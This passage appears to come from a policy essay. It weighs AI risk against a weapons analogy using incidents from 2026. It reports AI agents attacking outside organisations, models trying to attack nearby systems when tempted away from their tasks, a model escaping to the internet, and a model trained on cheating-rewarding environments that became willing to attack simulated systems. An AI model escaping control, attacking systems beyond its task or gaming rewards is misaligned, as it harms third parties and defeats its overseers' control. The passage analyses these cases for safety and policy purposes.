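1. **Whom does the weapon harm?** The agents of 2026 mainly harmed organisations that had no part in building or testing them. The companies suffered through delays, blame and political pressure. If a superintelligence escaped, no court might be left to send the bill.

2. **Does the harm come from making, holding or using the weapon?** It came from training and testing. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it had switched them off to measure what the models could do. Careful release is therefore not enough, and both companies had to halt work inside their own laboratories.

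3. **Can engineers remove the harm?** They reduced it. In a test that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of doing their task, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Yet within three weeks of that announcement another model had found its way to the internet. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 faulty environments that rewarded cheating, and it became willing to attack simulated systems. Better training environments should therefore help, although Anthropic doesn't think that cheating is the only cause.

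4. **Does the state have a substitute?** The companies had their existing models, which went on earning money while new ones waited, and they could continue smaller experiments. This made short pauses affordable. A long pause would be different, because customers could move to a competitor's newer model.

5. **Does a second builder add to the danger?** It did in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had separate accidents within months of each other, and neither company's caution could have prevented the other's. That gives some support to the models in which each project can cause a disaster by itself.
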